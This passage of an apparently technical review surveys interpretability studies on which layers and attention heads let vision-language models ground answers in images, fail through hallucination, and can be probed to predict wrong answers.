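| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11 points, but the map came from Qwen, so the gain doesn't show whether LLaVA-NeXT-7B had found the evidence itself. Liu and colleagues used Qwen's map because extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory. The four models with their own maps still gained about 5.5 points on average.

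Part of that gain may come from the prompt. With the highlighted image, Liu and colleagues also told the model to "only use words from the picture", especially those in the highlighted area. This instruction can easily raise an exact-match score. They also tested a prompt that told models to focus on the visual evidence, which changed scores by less than one point, but it didn't include the instruction about wording. Darkening the background also changes what the vision encoder receives, so it could improve the representation as well as the model's use of it.

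### When the prompt contains a false number

The evidence for text overriding images is more direct. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) used only photographs in which a model correctly counted the objects when asked "How many [objects] are there in the image?" The researchers then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the photograph contained, for example four waterlilies when there were three.

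When pictures had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number and repeated the prompt's false count in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more than four objects, they repeated it in as many as 80–90%. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. Even without a false prompt, the models were less confident of the correct count when there were more objects, and in two of the three models, lower confidence tended to accompany more copying of the false count.

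The model had already given the right count, so this design shows that the evidence was available without needing a probe. When the image comes first, the visual tokens are identical for both prompts, so the failure must arise at the text positions. Some of the copying could be ordinary instruction-following, since "Describe the four waterlilies" is a request to describe four, but the models often described the extra objects in detail.

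To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and counted how often the answer changed from the false number to the true one. They then removed the heads whose replacement had corrected the most answers, three together in Qwen2-VL and ten together in each of the other models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

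| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, all heads on | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads off | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| False number, selected heads off | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, all heads on | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, selected heads off | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct question correct, all heads on | 76.9% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
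| Direct question correct, selected heads off | 81.2% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

Removing a handful of attention heads nearly eliminated the copying and left ordinary counting intact. It did not correct every copied answer, though. The share of answers that gave neither the copied number nor the correct one rose from 5–12% to 19–26%.

The same heads also affected answers about colour. When a prompt named the wrong colour for an object, removing these heads reduced the share of answers that followed the prompt from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. This is the better evidence that the heads carry false information from prompts in general, because the researchers had chosen them using only counting questions. Removing the heads changed scores on two general benchmarks by less than two points.

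Layer 0, the first layer, contains seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision, five in Qwen2-VL and two in Janus-Pro, which has another in layer 1. A head in layer 0 receives input vectors that no layer of the language model has yet combined, so it could easily pass on a digit from the prompt before the text positions hold any information from the image. But only part of the mechanism is early, because the rest of the top heads are in layers 7 to 17, and one of the three that the researchers removed from Qwen2-VL is in layer 11.

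LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five of their top ten heads. They have different vision components but the same underlying language model, Qwen2. The copying heads therefore probably existed before either model learned to process images.

### Failed selection and failed relations

Most questions don't contain a false number, so copying can't explain most errors. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) studied questions that take several steps. To name the furniture to the right of a white refrigerator, for example, the model has to select the refrigerator, check its colour, find the object to its right and name that object. The GQA dataset lists the steps for each question and gives bounding boxes for the objects involved.

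The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, on 500 questions for each of seven types of step. At one layer at a time, they replaced the object's tokens with the average visual token, blocked attention from the answer position to the object, or set the feedforward output at the answer position to zero. They recorded the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer over all layers.

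They then compared questions the model had answered correctly with those it got wrong, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive d means the change did more damage when the model was right. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Step | Accuracy | Object tokens replaced | Direct attention blocked | Feedforward output removed |
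|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select an object | 60.4% | +0.75* | −0.19 | −0.80* |
| Resolve a relation | 44.8% | −0.17* | −0.32* | −0.17* |
| Verify a property | 86.4% | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.71* |
| Name an attribute | 67.4% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.33* |

On selection questions, replacing the object's tokens reduced the correct answer's probability to about 38% of its former value when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong (log-probability drops of 0.98 and 0.49). The model evidently depends less on the object when it fails. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between the two cases for direct attention but a large one for feedforward processing, and conclude that failed selection is mainly a feedforward problem.

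This is evidence against the idea that attention heads explain every grounding failure, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. Blocking direct attention at one layer leaves other routes open. Zhang and colleagues found that image information usually reaches the answer through the question's words, and nearby layers can make up for each other. We would therefore expect this knockout to have a small effect even if attention did the selecting.

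The negative sign in the last column is also hard to reconcile with the feedforward explanation. It means that removing the feedforward output reduced support for the correct answer more when the model was wrong than when it was right. If the feedforward step were causing the errors, removing it should reduce that support less when the model was wrong, or even increase it.

The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' account of relations. Blocking direct attention to the object produced the clearest difference there, concentrated in layers 28–35 (relative depth 0.78 to 0.97). It made the correct answer less likely, especially on questions the model got wrong, so late attention clearly matters for these relations. They interpret the result to mean that continued access to the object harms the answer, but the experiment doesn't show this.

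On VSR, a simpler benchmark where each question concerns a single relation between two objects, the strongest effects came from feedforward processing at the objects' own tokens. A model may therefore fail in a different place when judging "behind" in one step than when using it as part of a longer question.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the differences for selection and relations were not significant, but two of the effects at the answer position remained. Gupta and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's visual tokens distinguish less clearly between objects, so removing one object's tokens takes away less. For now, the finding about failed selection applies to one 3-billion-parameter model.

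In two other types of step, choosing between options and filtering by attribute, the model depended little on the object, whether its answer was right or wrong. With a grey or noisy image, it kept 51% of its normal accuracy on choosing and 66% on filtering, compared with 32% on relations. In choosing and filtering, expectations from training seem to replace the image even when the prompt contains no false statement, and none of the three interventions pointed to a particular place where this happens.

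### Losing the image during a long answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to stray from what the image shows. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) examined when this happens, using a sample of 700 everyday visual questions and 1,000 mathematical ones.

The entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, is high when many continuations are plausible. A word counted as uncertain if the entropy at that word was above 1.0. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two words gives 0.69 and one among three gives 1.10. More than 70% of transition words such as "however" were uncertain, and invented details tended to follow them. Attention to the image was also lower at these points.

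Qian and colleagues then compared words that matched the image with words that didn't. The largest differences were in layers 11–20, where matching words gave the image more attention and concentrated it on fewer patches. In one example, the vectors for the false word "Sea" and the correct word "Town" were similarly typical of grounded words up to layer 11, after which "Sea" became much less typical. The researchers conclude that hallucinations begin when these middle layers fail to link the text to the image.

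All of this evidence is correlational. Low attention to the image could cause a false word, or an earlier reasoning error could cause both. Attention weights also sum to one, so a longer answer leaves a smaller share for the image even when nothing is wrong.

The models rarely recovered from their errors. They started checking their work unprompted in only 4 of 63 cases, and when prompted to check, they corrected the error in 8 of 72. In one example, the model wrote "Let me check", but its attention to the image did not increase.

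Qian and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for attending to the image. One part of the reward applies to layers 11–20 at uncertain words, and another applies to all layers throughout the answer. The table compares this training with a reward for correct answers alone and with the full method, which also trains the model to check its work.

| Training | RealWorldQA | Geometry3K | MMHalu |
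|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 59.2 | 3.50 |
| Reward for correct answers | 69.7 | 62.4 | 3.81 |
| With attention reward | 71.7 | 67.3 | 3.92 |
| Full method | 72.6 | 68.9 | 4.12 |

The attention reward helped, which makes it more plausible that low attention was part of the cause. But this is poor evidence that layers 11–20 are the right place to intervene, because part of the reward covered every layer and no comparison model was rewarded for attention in a different range.

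In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 11–20 correspond to a relative depth of 0.39 to 0.71, well after the first-layer heads that copy numbers and mostly before the late layers that Gupta and colleagues associate with relations. These locations don't necessarily conflict. A copying head can cause an error only if the prompt contains something false to copy, and the model can get a relation wrong in the late layers even when it found both objects earlier. The studies also used different models and measurements, which could explain part of the difference in depth.

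## Whether the layers agree across model families

Studies place grounding anywhere from the first layer of the language backbone to the last few. Part of this spread comes from comparing layer numbers across models with different numbers of layers. In LLaVA-7B, the heads whose outputs did most to restore an object's name or box are in layers 11–16. In InternVL3.5-8B, they are in layers 16–22, so the two ranges share only layer 16. As fractions of each model's depth (32 layers in LLaVA-7B and 36 in InternVL3.5-8B), the ranges are 0.34–0.50 and 0.44–0.61, which overlap by about a third.

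Adjusting for model depth narrows the gap between LLaVA and InternVL from 5.5 layers to about 3.8. The middle of LLaVA's range is layer 13.5, which corresponds to layer 15.2 in a 36-layer model, and the middle of InternVL's range is layer 19.

### The reported layers on one scale

The table below applies the same conversion to other results. The GLM-4.6V-Flash row and the earliest Qwen3-VL-8B row come from *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026). That paper uses AUROC to measure how well a layer's attention separates evidence patches from the rest. The table calls this measure "layer-average attention", and it is nearly the same as the one in *Seeing but Not Believing*.

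| Model | Backbone | Layers | Measure | Reported layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 32 | Probe for a token's position | 12 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 32 | Activation patching of heads | 11–16 | 0.34–0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 32 | Top two localisation heads | 14 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 32 | Layer-average attention | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 0.44–0.59 |
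| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 32 | Knockout, object to answer | 15–24 | 0.47–0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 40 | Knockout, object to question | about 10 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 40 | Layer-average attention | 13–16 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Visual retrieval heads | 14–19 | 0.50–0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layer-average attention | 18, 22, 24 | 0.64–0.86 |
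| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Visual retrieval heads | 14–20 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer-average attention | 0–5 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Visual retrieval heads | 17–23 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Gaze heads | mostly 20–28 | 0.56–0.78 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Probe for a token's position | 7 | 0.19 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Activation patching of heads | 16–22 | 0.44–0.61 |
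| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Visual retrieval heads | 17–24 | 0.47–0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 3 | 34 | Layer-average attention | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 0.50–0.68 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | GLM | 40 | Layer-average attention | 15–20 | 0.38–0.50 |

Models with similar names and sizes can have different numbers of layers. InternVL3-8B has 28 layers and InternVL3.5-8B has 36, because their backbones come from different generations of Qwen.

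### Several depths for one model

In the table, depths for LLaVA-1.5-7B alone range from 0.34 to 0.75. Including Yu and Lee's "visual grounding" stage (layers 1–4) and the logit lens, which gave its best readings at about 0.78, would widen the range. These results are compatible because some studies measure encoding and others measure selection or use. Much of the disagreement between papers would therefore exist even if every model worked the same way.

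The results for Qwen3-VL are harder to reconcile because two measures meant to find the same thing give different layers. Layer-average attention separates the evidence best in layers 0–5, with an AUROC of about 0.75–0.77, but the visual retrieval heads, chosen for their attention to the target, are all in layers 17–23.

One possible reason is that AUROC depends only on how a layer ranks the patches, not on how much attention they get. Suppose one layer gives every evidence patch a weight of 0.0002 and every other patch 0.0001. Its AUROC is 1, although almost no attention goes to the image. Another layer gives half of the evidence patches 0.02 and all remaining patches 0.001. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it could pass on far more information about the evidence. The retrieval score adds up attention weights, so it would be higher for the second layer.

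A layer can also score well without using the question to select what it attends to. Annotated evidence is often a sign, a label or a prominent object, so a head that attends to such things in every picture will beat chance. Repeating the measurement with a question about a different part of the same picture would show whether the layer's attention depends on the question. Raghu and Pandev note that their attention results are correlational. Switching off the retrieval heads damages performance, which is much stronger evidence that the middle layers select the visual information relevant to the question.

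Shi, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*, also found that the middle layers worked best in Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller member of the family. They took an influential word from the text, found the image patch whose vector was most similar to the word's vector at the same layer, and drew a region around that patch. On 300 photographs, the region overlapped the labelled object most often when the vectors came from middle layers, with any overlap counted as a hit. This measure compares word and patch vectors and does not use attention, so it could peak in the middle layers while attention separates the evidence best in the first layers.

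Even for the same model and input, the depth also depends on which text position researchers examine. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 several solved examples followed by a new question. Each picture contained coloured shapes, and the label named the odd one out, such as "gray". Attention from an example's label concentrated on the odd shape in the middle layers, whether or not the model answered the new question correctly. Attention from the last position of the new question reached the examples' labels and the shapes they named only in the late layers.

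However, the model has to work out both the rule and the answer at the last position, whereas the label "gray" already names what to look for. Wang and Li also replaced the models' attention over image tokens with uniform attention, which lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with four examples from 69% to 45%, about the same as with no examples. This shows that precise attention to the image matters. They also take it as causal evidence for the middle layers, but the test they describe does not compare one range of layers with another, so it does not show which layers matter.

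The choice of task matters less, at least among tasks whose answer is a bounding box. Park and colleagues list the top 20 retrieval heads for each dataset they used. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 18 of the top 20 heads for RefCOCO are also in the top 20 for Toloka, a set of crowd-sourced questions about objects, and 17 are in the top 20 for the spatial phrases of RefSpatialBench. The top heads could differ more for tasks with other kinds of answer, which may be why the same model's gaze heads lie somewhat deeper.

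The remaining possible explanation is how the image enters the model. Raghu and Pandev link the early peak in Qwen3-VL to DeepStack, which adds image features in the first three layers of the backbone, whereas GLM-4.6V-Flash receives the image only at the input. This is plausible, but LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL also receive the image only at the input, and their layer-average attention peaks at quite different depths. Qwen3-VL also differs from GLM in its backbone, vision encoder and training. Comparing two versions of one model, with and without DeepStack, would show whether DeepStack causes the early peak.

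### Where models encode evidence

Different models encode visual evidence at different layers. In the table, the best layer for reading a token's position is twice as deep in LLaVA-7B as in InternVL3.5-8B. Veikherman and colleagues found that the layer also varies with the property being read. Even for one property and one architecture, further training can change the layers at which a probe succeeds.

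Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, demonstrated this with Molmo2-ER, a VLM with 36 layers, and MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot-control model that other researchers made from it by training it to produce actions. At every layer of both models, they trained an identical probe to turn the image tokens into a depth map, using the output of a separate depth estimator as the target. A pixel counted as correct if its predicted distance d̂ and target distance d satisfied

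max(d̂ / d, d / d̂) < 1.25

If the target is 2 metres, a prediction of 2.4 metres would count as correct, but one of 2.6 metres would not. The table gives the share of correct pixels.

| Layers | Before action training | After action training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 70.5% | 61.7% | 8.9 points |
| 9–27 | 70.1% | 60.6% | 9.5 points |
| 28–35 | 74.4% | 57.8% | 16.6 points |
| 35 (last) | 75.2% | 50.6% | 24.6 points |

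Action training made depth harder to read at every layer and reversed the trend in the final layers. Between layers 28 and 35, the score rose by 4 points in the original model but fell by 12 in the robot model. As a result, the best layer for reading depth is near the end of the original model, while the last layer is the worst in the robot model.

To find the cause, Hackett and colleagues removed either the attention or the feed-forward outputs from three layers at a time, training a new probe on the last layer after each removal. Removing the feed-forward outputs of layers 33–35 raised the robot model's score from 50.6% to 58.4%. Removing the attention outputs of those layers raised it by only 3 points, and removing the same feed-forward outputs in the original model raised that model's score by less than 2. The late feed-forward steps therefore cause much of the final drop. But the gain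 closes only about a third of the gap between the two models, so most of the gap must have another cause.

The drop need not harm the robot's behaviour. No later layer uses the image tokens that the last layer outputs, and the part of the model that produces actions uses keys and values that each layer computes from its input. Depth information could therefore disappear from the final output after the model has last used it. The study covers one pair of models and one set of robot scenes, with one training run for each probe in the removal tests.

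It also found that the residual stream isn't necessarily the best place to read depth. In the original model, the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to a given layer scored about 80–84%, compared with 66–75% for the full stream at the same layers. The stream includes everything in that sum, so it can't hold less information about depth in any simple sense, but its other contents presumably make depth harder for the probe to pick out. Two studies could therefore disagree about the layer for a given property because they read different vectors at each layer.

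### Where models select a region

The layers that select a region agree more across models. In most of the table's rows on selection, these layers are in the middle of the backbone or slightly later, and the causal tests on single heads fall between 0.34 and 0.71. Agreement is closest between models that share a backbone.

Park and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same language backbone but different vision encoders, projectors and image training. In their lists, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which both use Qwen2.5-7B, share 15 of their top 20 retrieval heads. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both use Qwen3-8B, share 18. Two random lists would share less than one head on average. Qwen3-VL-8B uses DeepStack, which adds image features in the early layers, and InternVL3.5-8B does not, so DeepStack seems to have had almost no effect on which heads select the region.

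The shared heads also matter in both models. The models in a third pair, Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, both use a backbone based on Llama 3. Microsoft and its academic partners designed Magma-8B for AI agents. Park and colleagues took the top 20 heads from one model and switched off the heads with the same layer and head numbers in the other. The table gives accuracy on 500 RefCOCO examples.

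| | Magma-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 68.8% | 85.8% |
| 20 random heads off | 64.0% | 77.8% |
| Its own 20 retrieval heads off | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| The other model's 20 retrieval heads off | 0.0% | 5.8% |

Oddly, disabling the heads identified in LLaVA-NeXT lowered Magma's accuracy more than disabling Magma's own. Magma's accuracy fell to exactly zero, which may mean that it stopped writing valid boxes rather than pointing at the wrong object. The LLaVA-NeXT result is easier to interpret because disabling the heads identified in Magma lowered its accuracy by almost the same amount as disabling its own.

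These transfers show that heads keep their role across VLMs built on the same pretrained weights, but not that the heads are at the same depth in unrelated backbones. Park and colleagues found heads of this kind in eleven models with eight backbones, but list the exact heads for only four, all built on Qwen. For other families, the best evidence for the middle layers comes from the work on LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone derives from Llama.

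The depth of the heads might be left over from the backbone's text-only training. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, provide evidence against this by training small models from random weights. In their simplest experiment, they trained a 12-layer transformer on transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what is happening in the scene. Each word had two unrelated vocabulary entries, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn that "book" in a scene note made "book" more likely in speech.

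They measured this with the difference

G = log P(word | matching scene) − log P(word | different scene)

averaged over 100 nouns and many contexts. G is zero if the scene makes no difference. It rose steadily during training. Early on, the words with the highest G were those whose two forms often appeared close together in the training text. That relationship later weakened while G continued to rise, so the model had learned more than which words occur together.

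A second set of 12-layer models learned from dialogues about photographs, with image features from an encoder that had never been trained on text. In both settings, Wu and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry information from the named thing to the position just before its name. They weighted each head's attention by its effect on the model's prediction error and selected heads with at least 30% of the weighted total on this route for text scenes, or 70% for photographs. They then switched these heads off and measured surprisal, −log P(word), which is higher when the model assigns the correct word a lower probability.

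| Scene | Training steps | Heads found | Average layer | Surprisal, all on | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| Text | 10,000 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| Text | 20,000 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photograph | 20,000 | 32.3 | 7.8 | 9.21 | 9.95 | 9.96 |
| Photograph | 100,000 | 35.6 | 7.7 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 9.42 |
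| Photograph | 300,000 | 34.2 | 7.8 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

The heads' average relative depth hardly changed during training, staying between 0.61 and 0.65, but the heads became more important. With photographs, about 32 heads already met the definition at 20,000 steps, although switching them off did no more harm than switching off random heads. The attention pattern therefore appeared before the model depended on it, so a researcher who examined only attention would date the start of grounding too early.

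These models are tiny by current standards, and counting layers from 0 instead of 1 changes the relative depth by 0.08 in a 12-layer model. Their results still suggest that a transformer can develop selection in its middle layers without first learning from text alone. Wu and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B but did not switch those heads off.

### Where models fail

Errors show the least agreement, although one study argues for a shared layout. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models about objects that often appear in a given kind of scene but were missing from the photograph. A model that answered "yes" had hallucinated the object. They added noise to the visual tokens, restored the output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time, and computed its indirect effect:

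IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. The grounding pathway consists of steps with a larger effect on correctly answered questions, and the hallucination pathway consists of steps with a larger effect on hallucinated answers. In each model, 26 to 48 steps passed the thresholds.

Liu and colleagues report that the grounding steps cluster in the middle and late layers of all five models, and the hallucination steps cluster in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. The table gives the relative depth of the three strongest steps of each kind, in order of strength.

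| Model | Layers | Grounding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 0.00, 0.64, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.97, 0.89 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32 | 0.63, 0.56, 0.53 | 0.22, 0.97, 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 40 | 0.08, 0.30, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.18, 0.48 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 0.79, 0.71, 0.68 | 0.96, 0.32, 0.00 |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.31 |

LLaVA and the two InternVL models roughly fit the description, but Llama-3.2-Vision does not, because its strongest grounding steps are all in the first third of the network. One is in its first cross-attention layer, where image information enters the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest grounding step is in the first layer, and the strongest hallucination steps are all in the last few.

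Liu and colleagues compared where the two kinds of step lie in six pairs of models and found no significant differences, which is the statistical evidence for a shared layout. They used Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and the p-values ranged from 0.23 to 1.00. With so few steps, though, the test could easily miss a real difference. For example, if 12 of 20 steps were early in one model and 8 of 20 in another, the p-value would be about 0.34.

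Comparing the models layer by layer gave no sign of a match either. The correlations between their effect-size profiles ranged from −0.33 to 0.24. Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether each correlation was close to zero. Two of the six pairs of models passed, which is evidence that their layer-by-layer profiles are practically unrelated.

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B were no more alike than models from different families. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shared layout comes from training, not the backbone. But the two models use different sizes of Qwen2.5, and no two of the five models share pretrained weights, so the study can't show what happens when the backbone is the same. The transfer of retrieval heads, by contrast, suggests that the backbone's weights matter a great deal.

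One pattern did appear in all five models. Restoring a grounding step usually supported the correct answer when the model was right and the wrong answer when it hallucinated. This follows partly from the scoring. If a step carries a third of the model's preference for its own answer, restoring it adds about 1 point when the original run favours the correct answer by 3 points, and subtracts about 1 when the original run favours the wrong answer by 3. The reversal shows that these steps carry the model's answer, right or wrong, but it is little evidence of where the error began.

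The intervention results are stronger. Liu and colleagues reduced the output of selected hallucination steps to a half or a quarter, which cut the hallucination rate by a relative 40–76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The rate fell most in Llama-3.2-Vision, from 18.4% to 4.4%, and least in LLaVA-1.6, from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of only about four answers. Reducing the output of random steps did not help in any of the three models tested.

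Each model thus has steps that promote this kind of error, but their location varies between models. These steps also don't account for every kind of error. On AMBER, a benchmark with separate questions about objects, relations and attributes, the same change reduced false statements about relations by 36–47% in three models but had little effect in the other two. For attributes, it clearly helped only Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B.

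The clearest evidence that models differ comes from the first layer (layer 0). In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that some models that turn images into discrete codes share a hallucination circuit that starts there. In these models, image noise causes a large change in the early layers that persists through the network, and much of the attention from the end of the prompt goes to the image in those layers. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they removed all attention in layer 0.

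| Model | Form of the image | POPE | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-U | Discrete codes | +4.2 | +16.9 |
| Chameleon-7B | Discrete codes | −1.4 | −4.4 |
| Emu3-Chat | Discrete codes | −30.9 | −30.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Continuous vectors | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Continuous vectors | −34.3 | −20.1 |

Removing the same layer's attention helped one model, hardly affected two and severely damaged two others, Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Those two take images in different forms, so the form of the image doesn't fully explain the results. Hegde and colleagues don't count Emu3 among the models with the circuit because the early change fades in its later layers.

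Removing all attention in a layer also disrupts more than the link between image and text. The first layer combines neighbouring words and parts of words too, so Qwen2.5-VL may have lost its ability to process the question. Blocking only the attention from text to image would be more informative. VILA-U answered "yes" to 81% of POPE questions before the change and 73% after it, while "yes" is correct for about half, so some of its gain could come from a weaker bias towards "yes".

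VILA-U also improved when it wrote captions, where a habit of saying "yes" can't help. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 10.3% to 7.1%. The new captions were half as long, but cutting the original captions to the same length lowered the share only to 9.5%.

To test whether discrete codes cause the early pattern, Hegde and colleagues froze the vision encoder and backbone of LLaVA-1.6 and trained two new projectors on the same 50,000 captions. One rounded its output to the nearest entry in a codebook, and the other was an ordinary two-layer network. Total attention from the end of the prompt to the image in layer 0 was about the same in both versions (26.0 and 25.5, summed over 32 heads), but image noise changed the early layers about six times as much with the codebook as without it. Removing layer 0's attention lowered the share of "yes" answers from 85.5%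 to 14.1% with the codebook, and from 13.7% to 8.7% without it.

The form of the image can therefore change what the first layer does even when its attention looks the same. But both versions were strongly biased after such brief training, so neither represents a normal VLM well. The result also varied with codebook size. With 4,096 entries, the circuit favoured "no" instead of "yes", and Hegde and colleagues can't explain why.

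Hegde and colleagues then tried the reverse, training an ordinary projector on top of VILA-U's backbone. The early pattern remained, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 81% to 99%. They conclude that the circuit is in the weights of a backbone trained on discrete codes. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the LLaVA-1.6 experiment, in which the pattern appeared although the backbone never changed. A model that answers "yes" 99% of the time may have a poorly trained projector, and longer training would show whether the pattern disappears.

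## Using layer evidence to monitor a model

A monitor is a program that runs alongside a model and estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong. It can read a hidden vector, a set of attention weights or the probabilities of the words the model writes, and it can do this before, during or after the answer. It usually outputs a single risk score. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system might decline to answer, pass the question to a stronger model or ask a person to check.

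Many methods for locating grounding are of little use for monitoring. Switching off a head changes the answer that the monitor is supposed to judge, and VELens needs a box around the relevant object. A monitor mostly has to rely on probes and attention weights, which can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

### Predicting errors before the first word

*HALP* (Kogilathota, Vallabha E G and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes on a model's internal vectors can predict a wrong answer before the model starts writing. Eight models answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and about two thirds of the questions were yes/no. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer, and its verdicts matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a 200-answer sample. The paper counted any completely incorrect answer as a hallucination, so the probes predict errors in general,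 including mistakes in arithmetic.

The researchers trained small neural networks on one vector at a time: the average of the vision encoder's output, the language backbone's vector at the last image position, or its vector at the last token of the question. They read the two backbone vectors at the start of the backbone, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and at the end. The table gives AUROC, with the middle two columns read at the end of the backbone.

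| Model | Encoder average | Last image position | Last question token | Best depth for the question token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 | End (0.93) |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 | Half (0.94) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 | Three quarters (0.92) |
| Phi-4 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | Three quarters (0.93) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 | Three quarters (0.91) |
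| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | Three quarters (0.93) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 | Half (0.93) |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 | Start (0.67) |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 | |

The question token gave the best prediction in seven of the eight models. This makes sense because the encoder has no access to the question and can only supply signs that an image is difficult. In those seven models, the three readings past the halfway point differ by at most about 0.04, so the exact depth hardly matters there.

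The question token reached 0.92 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the abstract of *HALP* lists that model, with a score of 0.79, as one of a few in which visual or mid-layer features dominate. The real exception is FastVLM, whose question token never scored above 0.67. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM combines image and text less thoroughly, but they did not test this.

### What the probes may have learned

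The researchers trained each probe on a random 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. Both parts contain questions from all six benchmarks, so the scores don't show how well a probe would do on a new benchmark.

A probe could score above chance just by detecting the kind of question, because some kinds are much harder than others. On average, the models got 47% of the questions about video and time wrong, but only 7% of those about attributes. Based on the average error rate in each of eight subject areas, a probe that detected only the subject area would have an AUROC of roughly 0.64. A probe that also detected the benchmark or the form of the answer could score higher.

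Two results suggest that the probes relied partly on recognising the subject area. At the first depth, probes on the question token already scored 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Phi-4. By then the token has passed through at most one layer, so it can carry information from some of the question's words, but there has been little opportunity to compare them with the image. Among the video questions alone, where recognising the subject area can't help, the average AUROC was 0.46, though this figure is unreliable because the test set had only about 34 such questions. On attribute questions the probes still reached 0.86, so subject area is clearly not the whole explanation.

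A text-only probe and a repeat with grey images would show how much the scores depend on the picture, but Kogilathota and colleagues report neither.

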